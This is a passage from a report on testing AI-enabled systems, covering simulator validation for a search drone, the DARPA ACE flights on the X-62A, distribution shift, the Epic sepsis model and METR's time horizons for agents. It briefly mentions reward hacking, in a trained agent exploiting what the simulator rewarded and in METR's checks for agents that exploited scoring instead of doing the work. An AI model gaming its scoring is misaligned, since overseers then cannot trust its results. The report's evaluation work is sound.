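The team should then state where people may trust the simulator, and for what. For the drone, the statement might cover winds up to 12 metres a second over open ground and damaged streets, and exclude collapsed buildings because the team made only six paired flights there. It should also give the drone's software version and the date. The Department of Defense advises updating the models as the system and its surroundings change, and each update may require new comparisons.

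A team needs a simulator because it cannot fly enough missions to observe a failure that happens once in a million. But the team would have to fly those missions to show directly that the simulator gets the frequency of that failure right.

The team can partly check the simulation by testing its components separately. In the earlier example, the drone crashed when a gust coincided with a lost signal. The team can fly on windy days, switch off the receiver well away from any wall, and compare the drone's drift with that of the simulated one. Weather records and signal logs can show how often each event occurs. If the two events are independent, multiplying their rates gives the crash rate of one in a million. In a narrow street they may not be independent, because the walls that block satellite signals can also funnel the wind. If a gust accompanies 5 per cent of signal losses instead of 0.1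 per cent, the drone will crash once in 20,000 missions, 50 times as often. Instruments left in such a street for a month could help measure how often the two events coincide, without any flights.

The team will miss other overlaps because nobody thinks to look for them. The Department of Defense warns against relying too heavily on simulation and says it should complement live tests, not replace them.

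### Moving learned controllers from simulation to the X-62A

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which DARPA began in 2019, is a well-documented attempt to move learned controllers from simulation to a full-size aircraft. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers took control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, but using the X-62A let it skip that phase and save a year or more. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests a more gradual route, from simulated physics to a small drone, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft the software is meant for.

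In the December flights, a real aircraft fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme for longer-range combat. DARPA reported no major problems. It found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not say how large they were.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four developers, reports that the flights revealed that the agent closed in on its target too aggressively to take a good gun shot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests. The simulator had evidently not discouraged the aggressive approach. An agent trained by reward will use whatever tactics the simulator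 rewards, including those that work badly in the air.

The team could make such corrections quickly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team's agents fly, be updated from the flight data, and fly again within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. The pilots aboard could independently disengage the learned software, so, as with runtime assurance, safety did not depend on trusting its newest version.

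The 100,000 lines of software changes average nearly 5,000 for each of the programme's 21 flights, so the flights tested software that kept changing rather than testing one finished system 21 times.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots did not have to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is evidence that the agents flew safely, but Kohler gives no score to show how well they fought.

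The flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The programme mainly tested the deciding and acting stages of the decision loop, which are easier to simulate because engineers have good equations for how an F-16 moves. Success there is weak evidence that a detector trained on simulated smoke would work in real smoke.

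*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports later tests on the same aircraft. In September 2024 human pilots flew with software that overrides commands that would break a safety limit, and some pilots tried to break the limits. The software passed all 14 test points. Even if the team had drawn those points at random, 14 successes would show only that the success rate is at least about 81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

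In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own agents had flown the X-62A to practise evading missiles in a project called Have Remy. The company said it had trained them on billions of simulated missions, and that students at the Test Pilot School flew them through more than 100 test points. The project also tested software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such software would help with validation, since every flight would add to the comparison. The company claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" in a press release. The Aviationist could not tell whether the developers had repeated the cycle of training and flight or gone through it only once.

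Other work aims to fill the gaps in the ACE flights. The Air Force plans to fit the X-62A with a radar so that agents have to work with real sensor data. DARPA's AI Reinforcements project is meant to study several agents fighting together with incomplete information. The Air Force's VENOM programme is also expected to use lessons from ACE.

### Combining results from tests of different realism

By the end of a test programme, the fire service may have results from 10,000 simulated missions, some bench tests and 200 flights. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose treating all such results as one "body of evidence". "Fidelity" here means how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings.

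Their example is a drone that detects people and vehicles. They varied the fidelity by blurring the video and by filming with a cheap drone and a better one. A map of the detector's errors showed that most occurred near the edges of the image. A team can use a finding like this to improve the more expensive tests by planning flights that keep the dummies at the edge of the camera's view. A developer who won't release the raw data might still share the map.

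Seif and colleagues call for recording how realistic each test was and measuring how the results of different tests relate to each other. They leave open how to calculate a combined result for an AI system. Purdue University's *Multi Fidelity Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), slides from the same research group, still list using high- and low-fidelity models in parallel as future work.

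For a single failure rate, statisticians already have a suitable method, called a control variate. Adding everything together would be a mistake. If the drone fails in 700 of the 10,000 simulated missions and 18 of the 200 flights, the pooled rate is 7.0 per cent, and the flights have almost no influence on it. The team can instead use the paired runs to correct the simulator:

estimated rate = simulated rate in all *N* runs + (real rate − simulated rate) in the *n* pairs.

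Simulator A gives 7 per cent over the 10,000 missions. In the 200 pairs, the real drone failed 9 per cent of the time and the simulated one 8 per cent, so the correction adds one percentage point and the estimate is 8 per cent. If *S* is the simulated outcome and *L* the live one, each counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the standard error is

√(Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*L* − *S*)/*n*),

which comes to 1.2 percentage points. The 200 flights alone would give 9 per cent with a standard error of 2.0 points. The team would need about 520 flights to match the combined estimate without a simulator.

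Simulator B shows why agreement on individual missions matters. If it also gives 7 per cent over the 10,000 missions, the estimate is again 8 per cent, but the standard error is 2.7 points, so the team would do better to use the flights alone. The correction also assumes that the paired flights have the same mix of conditions as the simulated missions. If all 200 flights were in clear air, they cannot correct the simulator's results for smoke.

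The method helps least with very rare failures. If none of the 200 flights or their simulated copies fails, the correction is zero, and a simulated estimate of one failure in a million does not change. But if the real rate were one in 1,000, the team would have an 82 per cent chance of completing 200 flights without a failure.

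## Measuring how data affect behaviour in the field

The estimate of 8 per cent applies to one version of the search drone's detector. If the developer adds 2,000 pictures of people in smoke to the training data and retrains the detector, the fire service will want to know how often the new version will fail in real searches. The general question is how changes in the training data affect behaviour under operating conditions.

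To state this exactly, let *f*(*D*, *s*) be the detector that training produces from data *D*. The seed *s* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. Let *R*(*f*, *c*) be the drone's failure rate with detector *f* in conditions *c*. Replacing *D* with new data *D*′ changes the failure rate by

*R*(*f*(*D*′, *s*), *c*) − *R*(*f*(*D*, *s*), *c*),

averaged over many seeds. The fire service needs this number for each of the conditions it expects, because the same new pictures can help in smoke and do harm in clear air.

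### Why a held-out set from the same source is not enough

Developers usually check a new version on a held-out set from the same library as the training images. Suppose 2 per cent of the library shows smoke, so a held-out set of 1,000 people has 20 in smoke. If the new pictures raise recall in smoke from 60 per cent to 85, the detector finds 17 of the 20 instead of 12. Recall over the whole set rises by only half a percentage point, which the developer could put down to chance.

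A larger held-out set would reveal that improvement, but not a flaw shared by the whole library. If all the smoke came from a stage-smoke machine, which makes white, cool smoke, a detector can learn to find people in it, score well, and then fail in the dark, hot smoke of burning timber. Splitting the library at random makes this worse, because the training and held-out images then share the same peculiarities.

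This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. Statisticians write the probability of an image *x* with correct label *y* as

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*).

A change in *P*(*x*) alters the mix of scenes the drone records but not the correct label for each image, whereas a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) alters the correct label for the same image. In a ruined town, a blurred warm patch is probably a person, but on flooded farmland it may well be a sheep. Training the detector on more images from the town would only make it more confident when it mistakes a sheep for a person.

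The equipment can also cause a shift. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by a group of universities for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a simulated lens and camera feeding a learned detector. The researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the picture as a worn lens would, and doubled or halved the resolution. These changes altered the results, although the detector itself was unchanged. The researchers had not yet calibrated the simulation against a real camera, so it shows that wear can affect the results but not by how much.

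### A change in the mix of conditions

If only the mix of known conditions changes, the fire service can recalculate the failure rate, provided it recorded the conditions of each flight. Suppose it makes 400 test flights:

| Conditions | Flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear air | 380 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Smoke | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All flights | 400 | 8 | 2% |

If half of real missions are in smoke, the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1.05, or about 10.5 per cent. Wiesbrock applied the same weighting to cats and dogs. Here it makes the failure rate five times as high.

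The second figure is also much less certain than it looks. Four failures in 20 flights give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 44 per cent for the failure rate in smoke. Even if the clear-air rate were known exactly, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. The 380 clear flights barely narrow this range. The team would need about 250 flights in smoke to estimate a failure rate of about 20 per cent to within five percentage points.

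The weighting also assumes that smoke in real searches resembles the smoke in those 20 flights. It covers only one detector, so the developer cannot use it to predict the effect of changing the training data.

### An experiment that would answer the question

To measure the effect of the new smoke images, the team needs at least three training sets: the original images, the originals plus 2,000 smoke images, and the originals plus 2,000 more clear-air images. The third set is needed because extra images of any kind might help. The developer trains the detector ten times on each set with different seeds, which gives 30 detectors. The team then flies them over dummies at surveyed positions, in clear air and in measured smoke. It randomizes the flight order and doesn't tell the crew which detector is aboard.

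Suppose the true failure rates are these:

| Training set | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1% | 20% |
| Original plus 2,000 clear images | 1% | 18% |
| Original plus 2,000 smoke images | 2% | 9% |

Without the detectors trained on extra clear images for comparison, the team would attribute the whole fall of 11 percentage points in the failure rate in smoke to the smoke images, although two of those points came from having more images. Training on the smoke images also doubles the failure rate in clear air. The fire service should therefore choose the detectors trained on extra smoke images if more than a tenth of missions are in smoke, and those trained on extra clear images if fewer are.

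Repeated training runs matter because two runs on identical data can produce detectors that behave differently. Suppose the failure rate in smoke typically varies by five percentage points from one run to another. If the team trains one detector on a data set and flies it 200 times, its estimate of the failure rate for that set will typically be off by 5.7 points. If it instead trains ten detectors and flies each 20 times, the typical error falls to 3.2 points with the same amount of flying.

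The experiment still requires many flights. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 18 to 9 per cent, the team needs about 225 smoke flights per training set, and more if the runs vary. To have the same chance of detecting the rise from 1 to 2 per cent in clear air, it needs about 2,300 clear flights per set. A team could therefore easily show that new data reduced the fault it was targeting but miss a new fault caused by the same data.

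Replaying recorded video through all 30 detectors would make most of the flights unnecessary, but it cannot show what the drone would have seen if it had descended for a second look.

An unsuitable site can undermine this design in several ways. If the smoke cannot be repeated, one detector may fly with 150 metres of visibility and the next with 80, and the team will need many more flights to average out such differences. If the site allows fires only at dusk, smoke always coincides with poor light, and no number of flights will separate their effects (statisticians call the two factors aliased). If nobody records where the dummies are, the team cannot count the ones the drone missed. If nobody measures the smoke's density, the team will learn that one training set did better in smoke but will not know whether real searches involve smoke of that density.

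### Experiments that left out part of the training data

Researchers have run the laboratory half of this experiment. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center reports a method called systematic inclusion/exclusion, which works in five steps:

1. Build a test set in which every condition appears about equally often.
2. Build one training set for each condition that leaves out all images with that condition, plus one that leaves out nothing, and make them all the same size.
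3. Train a detector on each set with the same network design and settings.
4. Test each detector separately on images with the missing condition and on images without it.
5. Check statistically whether leaving out a condition changed the results.

The study applied the method to satellite pictures of aircraft and trained 31 detectors. The conditions came from five factors: image resolution, type of landscape, hour of day, season and the satellite's viewing angle from vertical. Each image also had a random label as a control. Leaving out a real condition had a statistically significant effect, but leaving out a random label value did not. Resolution, landscape and hour affected precision, recall and a score that combines the two, while season affected only recall.

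This is good evidence that a designed experiment can identify which properties of the training data matter. The control is particularly useful because it guards against mistaking the effect of removing images in general for the effect of a particular condition. But the training and test images came from the same collection, and no detector was part of a machine that acted on its output. Testers can therefore use the results to choose which conditions to vary in flight, but not to estimate how often a mission will fail.

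*AVOIDDS* (2023), a study of detectors that spot other aircraft from the air, reports a similar result. A detector trained on fewer conditions did worse in every category than one trained on all of them, though it still found some aircraft in conditions it had never seen. The results also give reason to distrust guesses about which conditions are hard, because clouds seemed to make detection easier. This may be because aircraft stand out against a pale background and blend into the terrain in clear air.

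Leaving out one condition at a time becomes impractical when conditions interact. With ten factors at three levels each, leaving out single conditions requires 30 training sets, and leaving out pairs requires 405. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that training one aircraft detector took up to four hours. At that speed, ten runs on each of the 405 sets would occupy a single computer for almost two years. More computers would shorten the training, but no site could test 4,050 detectors in flight. The paper itself cut back from 100 repetitions in its quicker experiments to three for the aircraft images, starting with 25, 50 and 75 per cent snow scenes.

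The Acquisition Innovation Research Center suggests using covering arrays to choose which conditions to leave out together. This would reduce the number of detectors but would introduce some aliasing.

### Photographs from outside the original collection

Four older studies established that a good laboratory score can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. One of them, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), retested existing classifiers on 10,000 new photographs. These came from the same website as the photographs in ImageNet, a public collection labelled in 1,000 categories, and were selected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Even with this mild shift in the data, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

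The models that did best on the old pictures also did best on the new ones. This counts against the obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy, that developers had spent years tuning their models to the original test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to the selection procedure. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new pictures by how often people agreed that each one fitted its label. Only a few people judged each picture, so some ambiguous ones got in by luck. After a correction for this, about 3.6 points remained unexplained. For the fire service, this means that a small difference in how two teams choose test images can look like a large failure of the detector.

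Larger and more varied training data do narrow such gaps. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. They compared it with a conventional network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
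| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions and rooms | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

A held-out ImageNet score would have ranked these two models as equals. On sketches, one was more than twice as accurate as the other.

CLIP may cope with unfamiliar conditions, or it may have seen most of them in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) tested this by training CLIP models on web pictures with one style removed, such as drawings and other renditions. The models lost much of their advantage in that style. Varied data therefore seem to help largely because the training set covers more conditions. This is useful to a fire service that can photograph its operating conditions,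 but it helps much less with conditions the service has never seen, such as a survivor coated in plaster dust.

Researchers are still working on the gap. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses the new photographs as a test of natural shift, together with sketches and pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Newer models differ from older ones in their calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older models' calibration got worse on the new photographs, while newer models' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer models tend to be too cautious on familiar pictures, so a drop in accuracy brings it closer to their stated confidence. They are still less accurate on the new photographs, but a planner that relies on their confidence has a better chance of detecting the drop.

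### Shifts between hospitals, places and times

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten data sets with shifts in data that arose in practice, including animal photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. For one data set, the researchers trained a network to find tumours in microscope slides of lymph nodes from three hospitals. They tested it on slides from another hospital, which they chose because its slides looked most distinctive. The network was 93 per cent accurate on held-back parts of the training slides and 70 per cent accurate on slides from the new hospital. Training methods designed to resist such shifts did not consistently beat ordinary training.

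Pretraining on large image collections has since closed much of that gap, but the underlying weakness remains. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 90 per cent accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large models trained on pathology slides and found that all ten strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. Biological features outweighed hospital-specific ones in only one model, and only slightly.

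*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites the EarthShift benchmark, in which eight models built for satellite images lost roughly 15 to 20 per cent of their performance on new regions, sensors and periods. Pretraining on satellite images made models no more robust than pretraining on ordinary photographs. In the paper's own tests with artificially degraded images, the specialised models were also more overconfident than the general ones, at every severity of all three kinds of degradation.

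The models differ in design and size as well as in training data, so the specialised data may not be the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that only a study that varies the pretraining data while holding design and size fixed could settle the question. Five years after *WILDS*, researchers can measure a shift's effect on a finished model quite well, but they still have trouble identifying which part of the training data is responsible.

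### Models that score alike and behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) why one training run is not enough. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test, but by about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images. Networks that grade photographs of the eye showed the same pattern when tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

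Underspecification occurs when many different models fit the training data equally well and the held-out score doesn't show which one will cope with an unfamiliar condition. A fire service could approve a detector after 299 flights without a failure, ask for a routine retraining on identical data, and get a detector that has the same laboratory score but performs worse in smoke.

Later studies support this. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found in experiments that performance varied more on combinations of conditions missing from the training data than on those it contained. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models on tasks such as handling longer sequences than those in training. At some model sizes, models succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, with few results in between. The average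 over seeds can then be a score that hardly any model gets, so testers should report the spread as well.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a fielded product doing worse in an independent test than its developer reported is a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts the condition. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study's main measure was the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The result was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

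At the alarm threshold studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one alarm in eight was correct.

Distribution shift is only part of the explanation, because Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found a further problem at the same hospital. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the model scored 0.62 on predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding predictions made after doctors had begun tests or treatment for sepsis lowered the score to 0.47. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from records of what doctors already suspected.

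Epic revised the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients. Local training should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so validation at one hospital provides little evidence of how the model performs at another.

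### Golden data sets

A fire service that wants to compare detectors over several years needs a golden data set, a held-out test set that experts label carefully and keep as a lasting standard. It should contain the conditions that matter most, including rare ones, and a record of each image's source. The service can weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

The buyer or an independent test body should own the test data, because a developer who holds the data can train on it, even by accident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face-recognition software by having developers submit their programs and running them on images the developers cannot see. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise recommends making data collection and curation part of the Air Force's test process,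 which would give testers their own supply of data.

If the fire service has 500 pictures of dust-covered survivors, developers have good reason to want them, because they are probably the most valuable training images it owns. The detector needs some of them in the training set to learn to recognise dust, and the service needs others in the golden set to check whether it has. The service should divide them by exercise or disaster instead of by picture. Otherwise one frame of a survivor may end up in the training set and the next frame in the golden set.

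Even a secret test set becomes less reliable as a developer reuses it. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true recall of 80 per cent, and the set contains 200 people. Chance alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85 per cent on average, enough to meet the fire service's requirement. Versions of one detector share many errors, so the best score would be inflated by less, and the ImageNet retest suggests that people can overestimate this danger. The owner should still limit the number of submissions and report only total scores for broad conditions.

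The test set also becomes outdated as conditions change, for example when the service buys a new camera or builders start using a different insulation. One remedy is to replace a quarter of the images each year and give the retired ones to the developers for training. The developers then get the rare images after a delay, and the remaining three-quarters allow a fair comparison between last year's detector and this year's.

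### Synthetic data

Labels for computer-generated images cost almost nothing because the software that makes the images already holds the position of every object. *RarePlanes* (2020), the collection used in the experiment with 31 detectors, has 14,707 labelled aircraft in real satellite images and 629,551 in synthetic ones. A paid professional service marked the nose, tail and both wingtips of each real aircraft, and the labels went through two rounds of checks.

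A generator can also draw the same street, with the same survivor in the same position, at ten densities of smoke, which no test site can do. Any difference in the detector's output is then due only to the simulated smoke.

A detector trained on synthetic data may learn features that appear only in the simulation. If simulated smoke always has softer edges than real smoke, the detector can do well on more simulated smoke and poorly at a real fire. The Department of Defense lists how to establish the credibility of synthetic data among the open problems in testing autonomous systems, and warns that simulated environments often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare. Domain randomisation is a partial remedy. It varies colours, textures and lighting far more widely than they vary in reality, so that the detector cannot rely on any one of them, but it works only for properties the programmers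 thought to vary.

The fire service could test whether synthetic images help by adding a fourth training set to its experiment, with 2,000 synthetic smoke images in place of the real ones, and flying the resulting detectors in real smoke. The flights would be needed even if the detectors scored well on synthetic test images.

### Whether missing test sites are the main obstacle

This knowledge may be poor because researchers have nowhere to run the experiments. Evidence from electronic warfare partly supports this explanation. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center spoke to staff at laboratories and chambers where the US military tests jammers and radar receivers. Customers book these facilities year-round, leaving little time to retest a system after a change. Most tests are expensive, last a few weeks and yield a couple of thousand runs. Some developers of learned systems also doubted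 that the facilities were realistic enough, and all three programmes the center consulted had moved or were moving to flight tests. Comparing several training sets, with several runs of each, would be hard to fit into such a schedule.

Secrecy, rather than the lack of a test site, kept one of the few relevant experiments from the public. Researchers first developed the inclusion/exclusion method for Maven and demonstrated it on restricted radar images, so they had to repeat the work on open satellite pictures before they could publish it. An enemy's secrecy is harder to overcome. The Department of Defense notes that rival states conceal their equipment and tactics and actively mislead American observers, so even a perfect range might have the wrong targets. Ukraine's offer to let allies train on its combat data helps with realism but does not provide a controlled comparison.

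Data rights also limit what evaluators can measure, and better test sites would not remove that limit. The Michigan researchers could validate Epic's model without owning it because they had the patients' records, but they could not retrain it on other data to see what changed. The Department of Defense expects suppliers to claim that key data are proprietary and refuse to share them with government evaluators.

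Labelling takes a lot of time, but a good site reduces the work. The 225 smoke flights for one training set would produce 405,000 images at one a second, and labelling them by hand at 20 seconds each would take 2,250 hours. If the team has surveyed the dummies' positions and recorded where the camera was pointing, software can work out most of the labels.

The most serious alternative explanation to a shortage of test sites is weak theory. Nobody can predict from theory how a change in training images will affect a detector's behaviour in smoke, so each experiment's result applies only to one detector under one set of conditions. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center suspects that once a condition is common enough in the training data, a model handles it about as well as other conditions, but nobody knows how common is enough. More test sites would not by themselves produce the missing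 theory. The centre's earlier report, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), adds that academic researchers have paid little attention to the stages after testing the model alone, where most tests of complete systems take place.

Theory tends to advance where experiments are easy to run. In *Sometimes I Am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on artificial grammar exercises in which they controlled every sentence. Complex sentences led the models to learn the grammatical rule, while simpler ones led them to a shortcut based on word order. With intermediate mixtures, the outcome depended on the random seed. They could find this because their test environment was a text file, so they could repeat, vary and record its conditions exactly.

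The claim that test sites are lacking is therefore too broad for models that only label or predict. All four of the older studies used photographs, slides or hospital records, and similar work is usually limited more by access to data than by access to sites. The claim is much more convincing for machines that act, because stored data do not change in response to a machine's actions. For the search drone, it makes sense to train many detectors, use stored and synthetic images to find the few training sets that make a difference, and save the scarce smoke flights for detectors trained on those sets.

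## Building test environments for AI agents that use computers

Testing the search drone requires rubble, smoke and closed airspace. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks step by step, using tools such as a web browser and an email account. Because it acts on a computer, its test site can be a set of files and virtual machines that a team copies a thousand times overnight. Good sites are still scarce because somebody first has to build one that resembles the place where people will use the agent.

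### What the environment contains

The fire service might want an agent to organise its search exercises by finding a date at a training site, inviting volunteers and ordering dummies. A test of this agent needs tasks, such as arranging a dusk exercise for 30 volunteers in May. It also needs tools, accounts with the right permissions, a network, other people to answer the agent's messages, and a scoring method. The test harness, the software that connects these parts, gives the agent a task, passes its commands to the tools, returns the results, and records and scores the run.

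The service can run the test in a closed copy of its systems or on the systems themselves:

| Part of the test | Closed copy | Live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Invented staff | Real staff |
| Network | Copies of a few websites | The internet |
| Other users | Scripts, or another model playing the volunteers | Volunteers and suppliers |
| A mistaken invitation | Stays in the log | Sends people to the wrong site |
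| Repeating the test | Reset the copy and start again | The May date is already taken |

The copy will lack any surprises that nobody thought to include, such as a volunteer who will come only if she can bring her dog, or a booking website that changes its layout. Live systems produce such surprises without anyone planning them, but the agent's mistakes there affect people outside the test. As a compromise, the service could let the agent read live websites while a member of staff approves each outgoing message. If the staff keep correcting the messages, though, the test partly measures the staff, just as a test flight partly measures a safety pilot who keeps taking over.

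### METR's shortage of long tasks

The shortage is easiest to see at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. "Length" here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors attempt most of the tasks to establish the human times, and METR runs each agent six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

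*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If *b* = 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 94 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks. An agent with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on 97 per cent and 67 per cent. Short tasks barely distinguish the two agents, so a tester needs many long ones.

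In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five took 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

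If an agent solves three of five long tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Repeating the same five tasks helps little, because an agent tends to get the same result on a given task each time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third. A team would need about 130 separate tasks for each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 67 per cent. If each task takes a person 16 hours, one human attempt at all 130 would take 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work.

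The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

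Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the time-horizon scale. Difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since built a newer suite, whose first results appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. METR can measure longer tasks partly because it accepts this weaker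 ground truth, which is reasonable given what a year of skilled labour costs.

The suite also includes a few tasks with no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Faisal reports that the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

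OpenAI's records of its own agents are consistent with this result. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the agents' success rate as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 29 per cent for building environments in which to train and evaluate models. OpenAI cautions that these rates depend on which tasks its staff choose to give the agents. Still, both sources give little reason to expect that agents will soon build the missing test environments.

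### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Automatic scoring requires a task with a clear right answer, and a fair comparison with contractors requires a task that needs no background knowledge. Most office work meets neither requirement. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those multiples overstate the fault in the chart because Naam compares different tasks, and because an employee who knows the code needs less time for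 a job than a contractor who has never seen it. The estimates for newer models are also extrapolations, not METR's own measurements.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. The fire service would do well to give its agent last year's exercise requests, without resolving contradictions or supplying missing attachments, and ask the person who handled them to judge the results.

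### How the harness and the scoring change the result

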